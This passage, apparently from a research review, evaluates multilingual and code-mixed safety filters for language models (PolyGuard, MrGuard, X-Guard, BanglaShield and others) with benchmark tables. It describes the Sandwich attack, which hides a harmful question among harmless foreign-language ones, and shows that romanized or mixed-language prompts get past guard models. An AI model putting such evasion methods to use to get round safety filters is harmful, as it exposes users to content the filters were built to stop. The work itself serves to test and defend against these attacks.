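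The judge can also fail to return a verdict more often in some languages than in others. When Azime and colleagues tested different judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash returned no verdict for 5.2% of the unsafe English prompts and 36.3% of the unsafe prompts in African languages. Researchers who leave out these cases without counting them may be comparing easier requests in one language with harder ones in another.

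## PolyGuard, MrGuard and X-Guard: filters tested on mixed prompts

Three guard models from 2025 use translation in different ways. PolyGuard was trained on a very large translated set and MrGuard on English data plus a small translated sample, while X-Guard translates each prompt into English before classifying it. All three did better on mixed-language prompts than most older filters, although none of the teams describes deliberately adding mixed-language text. It is less clear how much the translations contributed to these results.

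### PolyGuard's translated data

The training set for *PolyGuard* has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and answers with safety labels, and 0.43 million come from real conversations with chatbots. Each translation kept the label of its English original, and GPT-4o labeled the real conversations.

The team paid speakers of each language to check 50 samples. Their majority verdicts on a translation and on its English original agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so translation rarely changed whether a text counted as harmful. The annotators agreed much less with one another (0.46), so the labels are a bigger source of doubt than the translation.

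The researchers fine-tuned three models on this data: Qwen 2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen they call Smol. They tested them on CSRT, whose prompts mix up to ten languages, and on Aegis, which contains both safe and unsafe prompts. The translated and mixed versions of Aegis come from Yang, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity*. They made the translated version with Google Translate and the mixed version by having GPT-3.5 replace selected English words with words from one other language. A harmless example would be "How can I improve my 字迹 before the 考试?"

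Each cell below lists F1 scores for the unsafe class on English, fully translated and mixed prompts, in that order. In the first column, the translated prompts come from MultiJail, which Yoo and colleagues used to build CSRT.

| Filter | MultiJail and CSRT | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, Qwen | 94.1 / 86.4 / 88.6 | 87.9 / 83.0 / 85.1 |
| PolyGuard, Ministral | 95.2 / 83.1 / 90.0 | 87.0 / 81.2 / 83.8 |
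| PolyGuard, Smol | 94.4 / 73.6 / 84.1 | 84.7 / 72.9 / 80.3 |
| MD-Judge | 91.2 / 38.5 / 50.0 | 83.0 / 42.5 / 74.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 / 78.1 / 79.8 | 67.4 / 62.2 / 66.9 |

The Qwen version scored 5.5 points lower on the ten-language prompts than on English, and Smol scored 10.3 points lower. All three versions had larger drops when the same requests were fully translated. The older filters' scores follow the same order. In their own tests of four filters, Yang and colleagues found CSRT easier than translated prompts for two, harder for one and about equal for the other. So there is little evidence that mixing languages adds difficulty for these filters beyond that of the foreign words themselves.

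The comparison isn't perfectly fair to translation, because PolyGuard's training data lacks four of MultiJail's nine non-English languages. These are Vietnamese, Swahili, Javanese and Bengali (for which Kabir and colleagues built a separate filter and benchmark). A prompt written entirely in Javanese contains no language PolyGuard was trained on, while a CSRT prompt nearly always contains some English, Chinese or Italian.

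The Aegis result has a similar explanation. Most of each mixed prompt is still in English, and MD-Judge, a filter trained mainly on English, loses only 9 points on the mixed version but 40 on the translated one. PolyGuard's English training could therefore account for most of its 85.1 on mixed Aegis prompts, so the score is weak evidence that training on translations transfers to mixed prompts.

CSRT is better evidence, because MD-Judge nearly matches PolyGuard in English but scores 50.0 on the ten-language prompts, compared with 88.6 for PolyGuard's Qwen version. A gap that large must come from something multilingual. It could be the translated safety data or the underlying model, since MD-Judge builds on Mistral 7B and this version of PolyGuard on Qwen 2.5. Fine-tuning Qwen on only the English part of the data and testing it on CSRT would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't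 report this.

### Removing the real conversations

PolyGuard's training data may already contain some mixed text, because people mix languages when they talk to chatbots. The paper gives no count. It does say that adding the real conversations makes the filter more robust on various kinds of data, including mixed text, and it supports this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient and trains again. These are the results for the Qwen version:

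| Training data | PolyGuard's own test (F1) | Multilingual benchmarks (F1) | Patronus AI benchmarks (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

None of the three groups of tests includes CSRT or the mixed Aegis prompts, so these averages don't directly measure performance on mixed text. Adding the conversations also made only small differences, and the researchers ran each evaluation only once.

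A CSRT score for the translations-only model would help, but it would not isolate the effect of mixed text, because the real conversations differ from the translations in other ways too. Their most common harms are sexual content and sex crimes, while the translated set has mostly non-violent crime and hate, and their labels come from a different process. To isolate the effect of mixing, the team would have to find the mixed-language messages in the conversations and remove only those.

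### MrGuard's small multilingual sample

Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) used far less multilingual data to build MrGuard, a filter that writes a short explanation before giving its verdict. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and 30,300 English prompts from the Aegis 2.0 training set. GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation for each label, then translated 2,000 of the prompts into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish and judged each translation again. The researchers discarded any translation whose new label conflicted with the old one. In the first stage of training, they used ordinary fine-tuning on these explanations and labels.

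The second stage used reinforcement learning on another 2,000 seed prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote a translation and two localised variants for each, with the variants using slang, local places and local institutions. To sort the results by difficulty, the researchers translated each one back into English and measured its similarity to the original on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Prompts above 0.85 came first, those between 0.7 and 0.85 second, and the rest last.

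The training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. Answer i, with reward rᵢ, then gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. A correct verdict earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. The reward also covered the format, how well the explanation supported the verdict, and, for the harder prompts, use of the prompt's own language.

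Neither stage has a step for mixing languages. Each prompt is in English or one of the four other languages, apart from any stray English words in the slang variants. A low similarity score for a variant can mean either that it is idiomatic or that its meaning has changed. Native speakers rated samples from 0 (the safety label changed) to 2 (both label and meaning stayed the same). Arabic translations averaged 1.98, but the most difficult Arabic variants averaged only 1.32.

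### English mixed with one other language

To test the filter on mixed text, Yang and colleagues combined English with a single other language, which is closer to how people write than CSRT is. They also tested it against the Sandwich attack. *Sandwich attack* (2024) introduced this as a series of five questions in different low-resource languages, with the harmful one in the middle. The MrGuard version surrounds the harmful question with harmless ones in Vietnamese. A shorter, harmless sandwich would be:

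> Hôm nay là thứ mấy? How can I improve my handwriting? Con mèo ở đâu?

The outer questions mean "What day is it today?" and "Where is the cat?" Both tests below use MultiJail's requests, and each cell gives F1 before and after the change.

| Filter | Safety training data | English → mixed | Original → Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 30,000 English, 6,000 other, with explanations | 98.2 → 96.7 | 96.5 → 92.4 |
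| GuardReasoner | 127,000 English, with explanations | 95.4 → 93.0 | 85.1 → 78.8 |
| WildGuard | 86,800 English | 95.2 → 81.8 | 62.8 → 45.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Undisclosed | 80.7 → 77.1 | 77.1 → 8.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 30,000 English | 86.7 → 45.6 | 36.0 → 2.4 |

The researchers treated every prompt in these tests as unsafe. A filter then can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall R:

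F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1)

MrGuard's fall from 98.2 to 96.7 therefore means that its unsafe-as-safe rate rose from about 3.5% to 6.4%. Llama Guard 3 missed roughly 95% of the harmful questions in sandwiches. (These are approximations, because most of the scores are averages over several languages.)

Both tests contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100. In their 2024 benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that an earlier Aegis filter scored higher outside English (73.1) than in English (67.6) on XSafety, which also has only unsafe prompts. The filter wrongly flagged many harmless prompts in low-resource languages, and the researchers suggest that this tendency explains the higher score. MrGuard does well on other tests that include harmless prompts, so it doesn't flag everything, but the paper gives no false-alarm rate for mixed text.

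GuardReasoner's result is the most relevant to whether filters need translated safety data. It learned from English alone and lost only 2.4 points on mixed prompts, so a filter can handle English mixed with one other language without translated data. Writing out an explanation may help, as the researchers believe, perhaps because the model has to work out what the prompt means before labeling it. But GuardReasoner also had four times as much English data as Aegis 2.0. MrGuard's ablations removed parts of the reinforcement learning but not the translations, and they did not use mixed prompts.

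The Sandwich results are harder to interpret, because a filter could miss one harmful question among several harmless ones regardless of language. A control with all the questions in one language would show how much the Vietnamese adds. The attack also lowered MrGuard's F1 from 93.5 to 81.1 on requests from XSafety.

### X-Guard's three modules

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, avoided multilingual safety training almost entirely. Their system passes a text through three modules:

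1. A language detector identifies the language and checks whether the text looks like a Sandwich attack. English text skips the next step.
2. A translation model turns everything else into English. It translates a suspected sandwich one question at a time.
3. A 3-billion-parameter safety model reads the English, writes an assessment and labels the text safe or unsafe.

The safety model was trained on about 100,000 English texts. Other models and filters voted on each text, and two votes were enough to label it unsafe. The researchers suspected that ordinary translation models had been trained on little harmful text, so to build training data for the translator, they used Google to translate about 39,000 harmful and harmless answers into 132 languages, which gave about 5 million pairs. They then fine-tuned mBART-50, a translation model that already covered about 50 languages, on data from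 this set.

In English, X-Guard labelled 97.2% of 500 test texts correctly. On translations of the same texts into the other languages, its accuracy was 70.4%, and the share of unsafe texts it labelled safe rose from 4% to 35%. Accuracy was 85.0% in Hindi but only 54.4% in Bambara, a West African language, which is slightly worse than the 54.6% it would have scored by labelling every text unsafe. The researchers traced low scores in several languages to translation failures.

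The 100 prompts written for the Sandwich test each contained three questions in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic or Vietnamese, and half of the prompts were entirely harmless. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly and Llama Guard 3 labelled 62%. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 74% to 89% for X-Guard and 52% to 71% for Llama Guard 3. Since both filters judged the same prompts, the 21-point gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 35 points under the least favourable pattern of errors, so X-Guard was almost certainly better on this kind of prompt.

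The paper doesn't report which errors the filters made, but they can mostly be inferred from the scores. If X-Guard's F1 of 82.49% is an average over both classes, then at 83% accuracy on 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts, it must have classified all 50 of one kind correctly and 33 of the other. By the same reasoning, Llama Guard 3's F1 of 55.59% implies that it got 50 of one kind right and 12 of the other. The errors were probably missed attacks, given how badly Llama Guard 3 did on sandwiches in the MrGuard tests and how much unsafe text X-Guard misses outside English. In that case, X-Guard missed 17 of 50 attacks, or 34%, though with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere between 22% and 48%.

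The test also suits X-Guard unusually well, because its first module checks specifically for the Sandwich attack, which Upadhayay and Behzadan devised themselves. An attacker who arranged the languages differently might get past that check.

### Where translating first should fail

Translating before classifying often works for text in one language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta, compared this approach with classifying the original text. With off-the-shelf classifiers, the best translation pipeline did better in 13 of 16 languages. When the classifier was trained on the same kind of data as the test, translation did better in only three of seven. It helped most in languages with good translation systems and plenty of text, and least in languages that already have the weakest protection.

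Dan and colleagues list mixed text among the inputs for which translation is most likely to add errors or shift the meaning. X-Guard's design shows how this could happen. Its detector can label a prompt as one language or as a sandwich, but "Exam se pehle main apni handwriting kaise improve karun?" is neither. If the detector labels this sentence English, the safety model receives the Hindi words untranslated. If it labels the sentence Hindi, the translator receives Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English words, but the Hindi in its training pairs came from Google Translate, which normally writes Devanagari.

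Romanized text could cause trouble even when it contains no English. Benton and colleagues found that a program trained on regular romanization often misidentifies the language of sentences romanized by people. Each such mistake would make X-Guard route the prompt incorrectly. These failures are predictions, because Upadhayay and Behzadan tested neither romanized text nor switching within a sentence.

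A large language model would probably translate such sentences much better than mBART-50 does, but it might refuse to. *Translate, then Detect* found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some toxic messages, so the classifier never received them. Fine-tuning the model on translation examples removed the refusals in every case that annotators checked, but it could also make toxicity detection less accurate in low-resource languages.

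*Going PLACES* gives some idea of how translation affects a filter's verdicts. It took human-written mixed prompts for image generators, translated only the non-English parts, and compared two filters' verdicts before and after.

| Filter | Safe before, unsafe after | Unsafe before, safe after |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2.13% | 1.57% |
| Perspective API | 5.27% | 4.97% |

After translation, the filters caught some prompts they had missed, but they also dropped almost as many warnings as they added. Some of the dropped warnings were plainly wrong. For example, one filter flagged a request for a picture of "a man holding igiya", but not after translation changed "igiya" to "rope". Others may have been right, but the comparison doesn't show which, because it measures only whether the verdicts changed.

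### What each strategy needs

The three designs need very different data, and each would need something different to cover a new language or form of writing.

| | PolyGuard | MrGuard | X-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | 1.91 million in 17 languages | About 36,000, mostly English | About 100,000 in English |
| Other data | None | Written explanations | 5 million translation pairs |
| To add a language | Translate the whole safety set | Translate a few thousand prompts | Add ordinary translation pairs |
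| To add mixed text | Mixed prompts with safety labels | The same, with explanations | Mixed sentences with English translations |

An advantage of X-Guard's approach for mixed text is that nobody has to decide whether the new examples are harmful. Ordinary messages in romanized Hindi or Hindi-English, paired with English translations, would teach the translator most of what it lacks, though it would still need to learn some harmful vocabulary. The language detector would need the same kinds of text. The drawback is that a single bad translation can cause an otherwise good filter to miss the harm.

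PolyGuard and MrGuard judge the original text, so they avoid that weakness, but new training examples could make them flag harmless mixed prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a filter from Astroware AI, warns that if a language or script appears in training mainly as a way to disguise attacks, a filter can learn to treat the language itself as a sign of danger. Astroware's developers therefore wrote a harmless counterpart for each kind of harmful prompt, with the same topic and similar vocabulary, and spread both across 46 languages. By the same reasoning, a developer who adds mixed-language attacks to PolyGuard's or MrGuard's data should add an equal number of harmless mixed prompts.

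## BanglaShield: a filter trained on one written form or on three

In October 2026, Kabir and colleagues tested directly whether safety training in one written form of Bangla (Bengali) protects against prompts in another. They trained four versions of the same small filter, one on each of three forms (Bangla script, romanized Bangla, and Bangla mixed with another language) and one on all three together, then tested each version on all three forms. Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to mixed prompts but hardly at all to romanized ones.

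### One prompt in three forms

BanglaShield is the name of both the filter and its corpus of 10,245 Bangla prompts, which come from six earlier datasets. Four of these (LinguaSafe, XSafety, IndicSafe and MultiJail) consist mostly of material translated or adapted from English, so training on their Bangla-script versions is close to training on translated safety data. The fifth, BanglaSafe, covers crimes and abuses in Bangladesh, and native speakers wrote or reviewed its prompts. The sixth is a collection of negative product reviews, which a program turned into customer support requests. These requests make up most of the harmless prompts.

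Each prompt has one of four labels: safe, offensive, harmful or severe. "Offensive" means insulting or discriminatory text that doesn't ask for harmful help, while "harmful" and "severe" are for lower-risk and higher-risk requests. Fixed rules converted each dataset's own categories into these labels, and nobody checked the prompts individually.

A translation model, instructed to change only the script, produced the romanized form. All three forms of a prompt have the same label and belong to the same split, so the filter never trains on another form of a test prompt. The splits contain 7,172 prompts for training, 1,024 for validation and 2,049 for testing.

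### Translate, align, replace

For the mixed form, the researchers chose English for 60% of the prompts, Hindi for 25% and Urdu for 15%. They then mixed each prompt in three steps:

1. A translation model renders the whole prompt in the chosen language.
2. An alignment program matches words in the Bangla prompt to words in the translation.
3. A program replaces a random 35 to 50% of the matched words with their counterparts.

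If wⱼ is the word at position j in the Bangla prompt and a(j) is its match in the translation, the word at that position in the mixed prompt is

mⱼ = a(j) if j is in S, and mⱼ = wⱼ otherwise.

S is a random selection from E, the positions with a match. Its size is about p × |E|, where p is drawn uniformly from 0.35 to 0.50. If p is 0.4 and eight of a prompt's nine words have a match, the program replaces about three words (0.4 × 8 = 3.2), or 0.33 of the prompt. The share of words replaced averages 0.40 in the test set.

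One of the harmless prompts that Kabir and colleagues print is a complaint that ends by asking how to get help from the seller. Here is that question, word by word, in the three forms:

| Meaning | Bangla script | Romanized | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the seller's | বিক্রেতার | Bikretar | seller |
| near (to) | কাছে | kache | কাছে |
| how | কীভাবে | kibhabe | কীভাবে |
| help | সহায়তা | sohayota | for |
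| shall I ask for | চাইব | chaibo | চাইব |

The alignment program has matched সহায়তা ("help") to "for", so the customer's request is lost from the mixed prompt. "Seller" has also lost the Bangla ending that the next word requires. The researchers acknowledge that the method does not account for grammar and that some mixed prompts may be ungrammatical.

The same kind of error can remove the harm from a harmful prompt. Another example in the paper is a request for ways to discourage cancer patients from getting treatment. In the mixed version, the Hindi word for "treatment" replaces the Bangla word for "discourage", leaving something like "how will you treat cancer patients?" The prompt is still labeled "harmful", so classifying it as safe counts as missing an attack. The paper doesn't report how often this happens.

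The corpus also lacks prompts that deliberately mix Bangla and English entirely in Latin letters, although many people write this way. Its mixed prompts keep the Bangla words in Bangla script, and its romanized prompts contain no deliberate mixing. A person typing on a phone might well write "Seller er kache kibhabe help chaibo?"

### What existing models and filters miss

Kabir and colleagues first asked six language models to label the test prompts. They also ran three existing guard models, whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe". The table gives the unsafe-as-safe rate, counting all three unsafe levels.

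| System | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| *Average of the six* | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
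| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |

Mixing made little difference. Without Command A+, the average rise from Bangla script to mixed text was less than 1 point. The paper opens with an atypical example, a severe prompt that all six language models flagged in Bangla script but five labelled safe when mixed. Which language was added hardly mattered either. The models' average macro-F1 fell by 2.6 points with English, 2.2 with Hindi and 1.8 with Urdu.

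Romanization reduced detection much more, including in the two best guard models, IndicGuard and PolyGuard. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put safety data into ten Indian languages, including Bangla, with about 25,000 training examples per language. They describe no romanized training text. *PolyGuard* lists 17 training languages, including Hindi but not Bangla. Yet the two filters did about equally well on Bangla script, and both missed roughly twice as many unsafe prompts after romanization. Translated Bangla data therefore gave IndicGuard no visible advantage on romanized Bangla, although the two filters also differ in size and underlying model.

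Llama Guard 3 flags more prompts, both harmful and safe, when they are romanized, and this is the only reason it seems to improve. Its false alarm rate on safe prompts rose from 1.0% to 19.8%. *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety filters for Polish, lists eight languages for Llama Guard, and Bangla is not among them.

The rates in Bangla script probably overstate how much real harm these systems miss. The conversion rules label every XSafety prompt about mental health "harmful" and every one about ethics "offensive". *BanglaVeilGuard* (Hassan and Hossain, 2026), a second Bangla benchmark that also draws on XSafety, prints two questions that it treats as harmless, one about how to talk calmly with a friend who is always negative and one about balancing privacy with the public interest. If these came from XSafety, as their topics suggest, BanglaShield would count them as unsafe. XSafety supplies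 520 of the 1,351 unsafe test prompts, so these labels matter a good deal for the 47.0%. They matter less for the change between forms, because each form has the same prompts and labels.

The labels on severe prompts are less open to dispute. IndicGuard missed 16.4% of these prompts in Bangla script, 18.4% in mixed form and 51.5% in romanized form. PolyGuard missed 16.2%, 18.6% and 44.5%, respectively. Doubtful labels alone therefore do not explain the large effect of romanization.

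Kabir and colleagues also had the six language models answer the unsafe prompts. Without a filter, the models complied with 35.8% of harmful and severe prompts in Bangla script and 34.0% of romanized ones. The averages were close, but individual models differed between scripts. GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 44.2% in Bangla script to 53.0% in romanized text, while Command A+'s fell from 32.0% to 17.8%. Command A+ also responded badly to romanized prompts that deserved a normal answer, so it probably failed to understand many of them. Putting IndicGuard in front of the models cut average compliance to 16.5% in Bangla script but only to 22.6% in romanized text. The paper doesn't report the same test with BanglaShield.

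IndicGuard's own evaluation implies that it flagged at least a quarter of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts for measuring over-refusal. Bramhecha and colleagues report that it flagged 0.00% of them, but their percentages fit 450 prompts of which they counted only one as safe. The percentages also fit 263 flagged prompts in total, and only 200 prompts in the set are unsafe, so IndicGuard must have flagged at least 63 of the safe ones. On BanglaShield's safe prompts in Bangla script, its false-alarm rate was 10.6%.

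Filters that check answers instead of prompts also have trouble with Bangla. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced BanglaSafe, compared two such filters with a judge model on answers from 18 language models. Agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.667 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard but only 0.014 for Llama Guard 4.

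Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.4% of the answers, while the judge rated 53.6% at least partly harmful. Islam and colleagues suggest that the two disagree because Llama Guard 4 uses a narrower definition of unsafe, but that can explain only part of the disagreement. If the judge had also rejected every answer that Llama Guard 4 flagged, kappa would have been about 0.27, higher than it was. Llama Guard 4 must therefore have flagged many answers that the judge accepted.

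### The training matrix

BanglaShield itself is a fine-tuned version of MuRIL, an encoder (a model that turns text into numbers for classification and doesn't write answers) with 237 million parameters. The three single-form versions learned from the same 7,172 prompts with the same labels, and only the writing differed. The full version learned from all 21,516 texts. These are the macro-F1 scores on the three test sets:

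| Training text | Bangla script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanized only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

In the first row, the filter trained on translated data in one script lost 10.9 points when the test prompts were mixed, but it still worked. This is plausible because about 60% of the words in a mixed prompt are unchanged Bangla words, though in some prompts the replaced words will have included the ones that signalled harm.

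Training on synthetic mixed prompts recovered most of this loss, at least on mixed prompts made by the same program. It beat Bangla-script training by 9.6 points on the mixed test with the same number of examples. Accuracy on that test was 87.1%, compared with 78.7% for Bangla-script training, a difference of about 170 prompts. However, the filter trained on mixed prompts scored 6 points lower on ordinary Bangla script.

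Neither version was much use on romanized text. The Bangla-script version scored 39.4, only slightly above the 36.0 that a rule would score by recognising the product reviews and labelling everything else "harmful". The paper doesn't report how often the single-form versions labelled unsafe prompts as safe, so it is unclear whether their errors were mostly unsafe prompts let through or safe ones flagged.

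The filter trained on romanized text failed just as badly in the other direction. It did worse on mixed text (34.6) than on pure Bangla script (44.7), even though most of the mixed prompts contain English words in Latin letters. Sharing some Latin letters with the training text evidently isn't enough for the filter to work on mixed prompts.

The failure is surprising because MuRIL had already been trained on romanized Bangla. *MuRIL* (Khanuja, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original training data included Bangla sentences paired with romanized versions, some of them romanized by hand. It also reports a test in which the model was fine-tuned on English examples of a reasoning task (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The model then scored 74.1% on Indian languages in native script and 64.7% on romanized versions, a far smaller drop than BanglaShield's. Fine-tuning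 on English may have helped with the romanized text, because English also uses Latin letters, but neither paper tests this. Either way, a model trained to read both scripts doesn't automatically apply safety training in one script to the other.

Training on all three forms gave the best score on every test, including the one in Bangla script. Kabir and colleagues conclude that a stable filter needs romanized data plus at least one of the other two forms. But they did not train a filter on two forms, so a developer who already has Bangla-script and romanized data can't tell from these results whether adding mixed prompts would still help. All three added languages appeared in both the training and test prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on Bangla-English prompts would protect against Bangla-Hindi ones.

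### Shared generators and easy safe prompts

The main reason to doubt the high scores is that the same programs produced the training and test text. A filter can learn patterns specific to one translation model, one alignment program and one romanizer. Benton and colleagues report this problem in an earlier team's language identifier, which did much worse on sentences romanized by people than on machine-romanized ones. BanglaShield's score of 84.4 on romanized prompts may be too high for the same reason, and the paper has no test on romanized or mixed prompts written by people.

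The full version also had three times as many examples as the others. This could explain why it scored slightly higher than the version trained only on the test form, by 0.6 points for Bangla script, 2.4 for mixed text and 4.2 for romanized text. It can't plausibly explain the rise from 39.4 to 84.4. A fairer comparison would give the full version the same number of examples as the others, with a third of the prompts in each form.

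Kabir and colleagues trained the final filter only once, so their confidence interval of 82.7 to 85.9 for romanized text reflects the choice of test prompts, not how much the score would vary if they retrained it. Differences of a point or two in the matrix are therefore unreliable, but the 40-point gaps are large enough to trust.

The safe prompts are a more serious problem. Of the 698 in the test set, 576 are product reviews inserted into about ten fixed templates that also appear in the training data. BanglaShield labelled all 576 correctly in every form, but a filter could do that just by recognising the templates. These results therefore provide almost no evidence of how BanglaShield would treat an ordinary question on a sensitive subject.

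The paper doesn't report false alarms for BanglaShield, but the other scores it gives imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 17 safe prompts in Bangla script and 23 or 24 in romanized form. All of these were among the 122 safe prompts that weren't reviews, so the false-alarm rate on those 122 was about 14% in Bangla script and 19% in romanized form. Gemma 4 flagged only 3 of all 698 safe prompts in either form. BanglaShield rarely labels unsafe prompts as safe (0.7% in Bangla script, 1.0% mixed and 0.4% romanized), but it over-flags safe prompts more than its overall scores suggest.

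BanglaShield's lead of more than 40 points over the language models has a similar weakness, because it learned the conversion rules from thousands of examples, while the language models got only the names of the four labels. The paper also says that BanglaShield handles local harms that the language models miss. Its evidence is that BanglaShield labelled 84.3% of the BanglaSafe prompts correctly in Bangla script, compared with the language models' average of 9.0%. But the rules label 88 of the 108 BanglaSafe test prompts "severe", so a filter that recognised the dataset's style and always answered "severe" would score 81.5%.

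Local harms need their own data, though. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts from twelve English safety datasets for 20 terms connected with crime and abuse in Bangladesh, such as *yaba* (a methamphetamine pill) and *hundi* (an informal way of moving money). They found a single match, "dowry". Translating those datasets would give a filter almost no examples with these terms in any script.

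### The same test on tweets written by people

An older study offers a check on the problem of shared generators. Das, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali*, collected 5,071 tweets in Bangla script and 5,107 in romanized Bangla, which often includes English phrases. Annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal. One of the models that the researchers fine-tuned was MuRIL, the encoder behind BanglaShield. Its macro-F1 on the romanized tweets, here on a scale of 0 to 100, depended on the training data as follows:

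| Training tweets | Macro-F1 on romanized tweets |
|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 26.9 |
| Bangla script, then 96 romanized | 50.7 |
| Bangla script, then 192 romanized | 67.1 |
| Bangla script, then 384 romanized | 75.1 |
| Romanized only | 78.8 |
| Both together | 80.0 |

Labelling every tweet "normal" would score about 22, so training on Bangla script alone was nearly useless here too. BanglaShield's romanizer therefore can't be the only reason such training fails to carry over to romanized text. The remedy also worked on irregular human spelling. With only 384 romanized tweets, the model came within 4 points of one trained on the full romanized set of roughly 3,600.

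Safety prompts may need more than that, because a harmful request can consist entirely of ordinary words. The researchers found many of the tweets by searching for abusive words, and a model can quickly learn the common spellings of a few dozen insults. The tweets also differed between the two scripts, so their topics may have differed as well as their spelling.

The study has no comparable test for mixed text in Bangla script. Islam and colleagues had native speakers write or review casual Bangla prompts with many English words, and language models gave at least partly harmful answers to 45.8% of these, compared with 63.3% for formal Bangla. But the casual prompts used the pretext of a friend asking for help, while the formal ones used that of a newspaper investigation, so the gap is better evidence for the effect of the pretext than for the effect of mixing.

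### BanglaVeilGuard's six forms

Hassan and Hossain's BanglaVeilGuard covers Bangla mixed with English nouns in Latin letters, the form that BanglaShield lacks. Its 2,366 prompts come in six forms: this one, standard Bangla, romanized Bangla, Bangla script with English nouns, misspelled Bangla and regional dialect. Rules produced all but the standard and dialect prompts.

The filter is much simpler than BanglaShield. It counts short sequences of letters and words, both in the original prompt and in cleaned-up versions of it, and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe, safe or sensitive but harmless. It then applies two thresholds:

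- If the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.43, it refuses the prompt.
- Otherwise, if the most likely label has a probability of 0.55 or less, it marks the prompt for review.

For example, a prompt with probabilities of 0.40 for unsafe, 0.35 for safe and 0.25 for sensitive goes to review. In the experiments, prompts marked for review never reached the chat model, so the user would experience review much like a refusal. Unfamiliar spelling can therefore block a harmless prompt by lowering the filter's confidence.

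Hassan and Hossain compared BanglaShield with two multilingual filters. They describe a test set of 354 prompts, 204 of them unsafe. But the reported detection rate of 88.5% doesn't match any whole number of prompts out of 204, though it does match 85 out of 96. The other percentages in this comparison also fit a smaller test of 186 prompts, with 31 in each form.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
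|---|---|---|
| BanglaVeilGuard | 85 of 96 (88.5%) | 18 of 90 (20.0%) |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 53 of 96 (55.2%) | 12 of 90 (13.3%) |
| Nemotron 8B | 40 of 96 (41.7%) | 32 of 90 (35.6%) |

The table leaves out the effect of the review rule. With the rule, the filter blocked 90 of the 96 unsafe prompts sent to TituLLM, a Bangla model that refused nothing by itself, but it also blocked 38 of the 90 harmless ones. That is 5 more unsafe prompts and 20 more harmless ones than without the rule.

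Dialect speakers would have harmless prompts blocked most often. The filter blocked 11 of the 15 harmless dialect prompts, compared with 5 of 15 in standard Bangla. It also blocked 5 of 15 harmless prompts in Bangla with English nouns in Latin letters. It let through 2 of 16 unsafe prompts in that mixed form and 1 of 16 in standard Bangla, but with so few prompts, a difference of one doesn't show that the filter is worse at catching unsafe prompts in the mixed form.

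BanglaVeilGuard was trained on all six written forms, and its developers did not train a version without the mixed or romanized prompts, so its results can't show whether those examples helped. The filter's input also includes the name of each prompt's written form, which the benchmark supplies. In a real chat service, another program would have to identify the form first, and its mistakes would add to the filter's own.

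## TukaBench and the realism of generated mixed text

A program generated BanglaShield's mixed prompts, and no Bangla speaker checked them. *TukaBench* covers African languages, and bilingual speakers corrected its mixed prompts until they sounded natural. Most models tested gave harmful answers to these prompts about as often as to the same requests in an African language alone, or less often. Natural mixing may therefore weaken refusals less than the artificial mixtures in CSRT do, which matters for anyone generating mixed-language attacks as training data.

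### A model's drafts, corrected by speakers

The *TukaBench* team had people in Nigeria write harmful prompts in English on local subjects, such as mobile-money scams, then removed the prompts that GPT-5.2 refused easily, leaving 343. Native speakers of seven languages corrected machine translations of these prompts and replaced places and institutions with ones familiar to speakers of each language.

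The team made mixed versions in six of the languages (Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba), but had no time to validate a seventh set in isiXhosa. A small open model, AfriqueQwen-8B, drafted each mixed version from the English prompt, its full translation and three examples of natural mixing. One bilingual speaker per language then rewrote only the drafts that sounded unnatural. The researchers checked ten prompts per batch for preserved intent and natural mixing.

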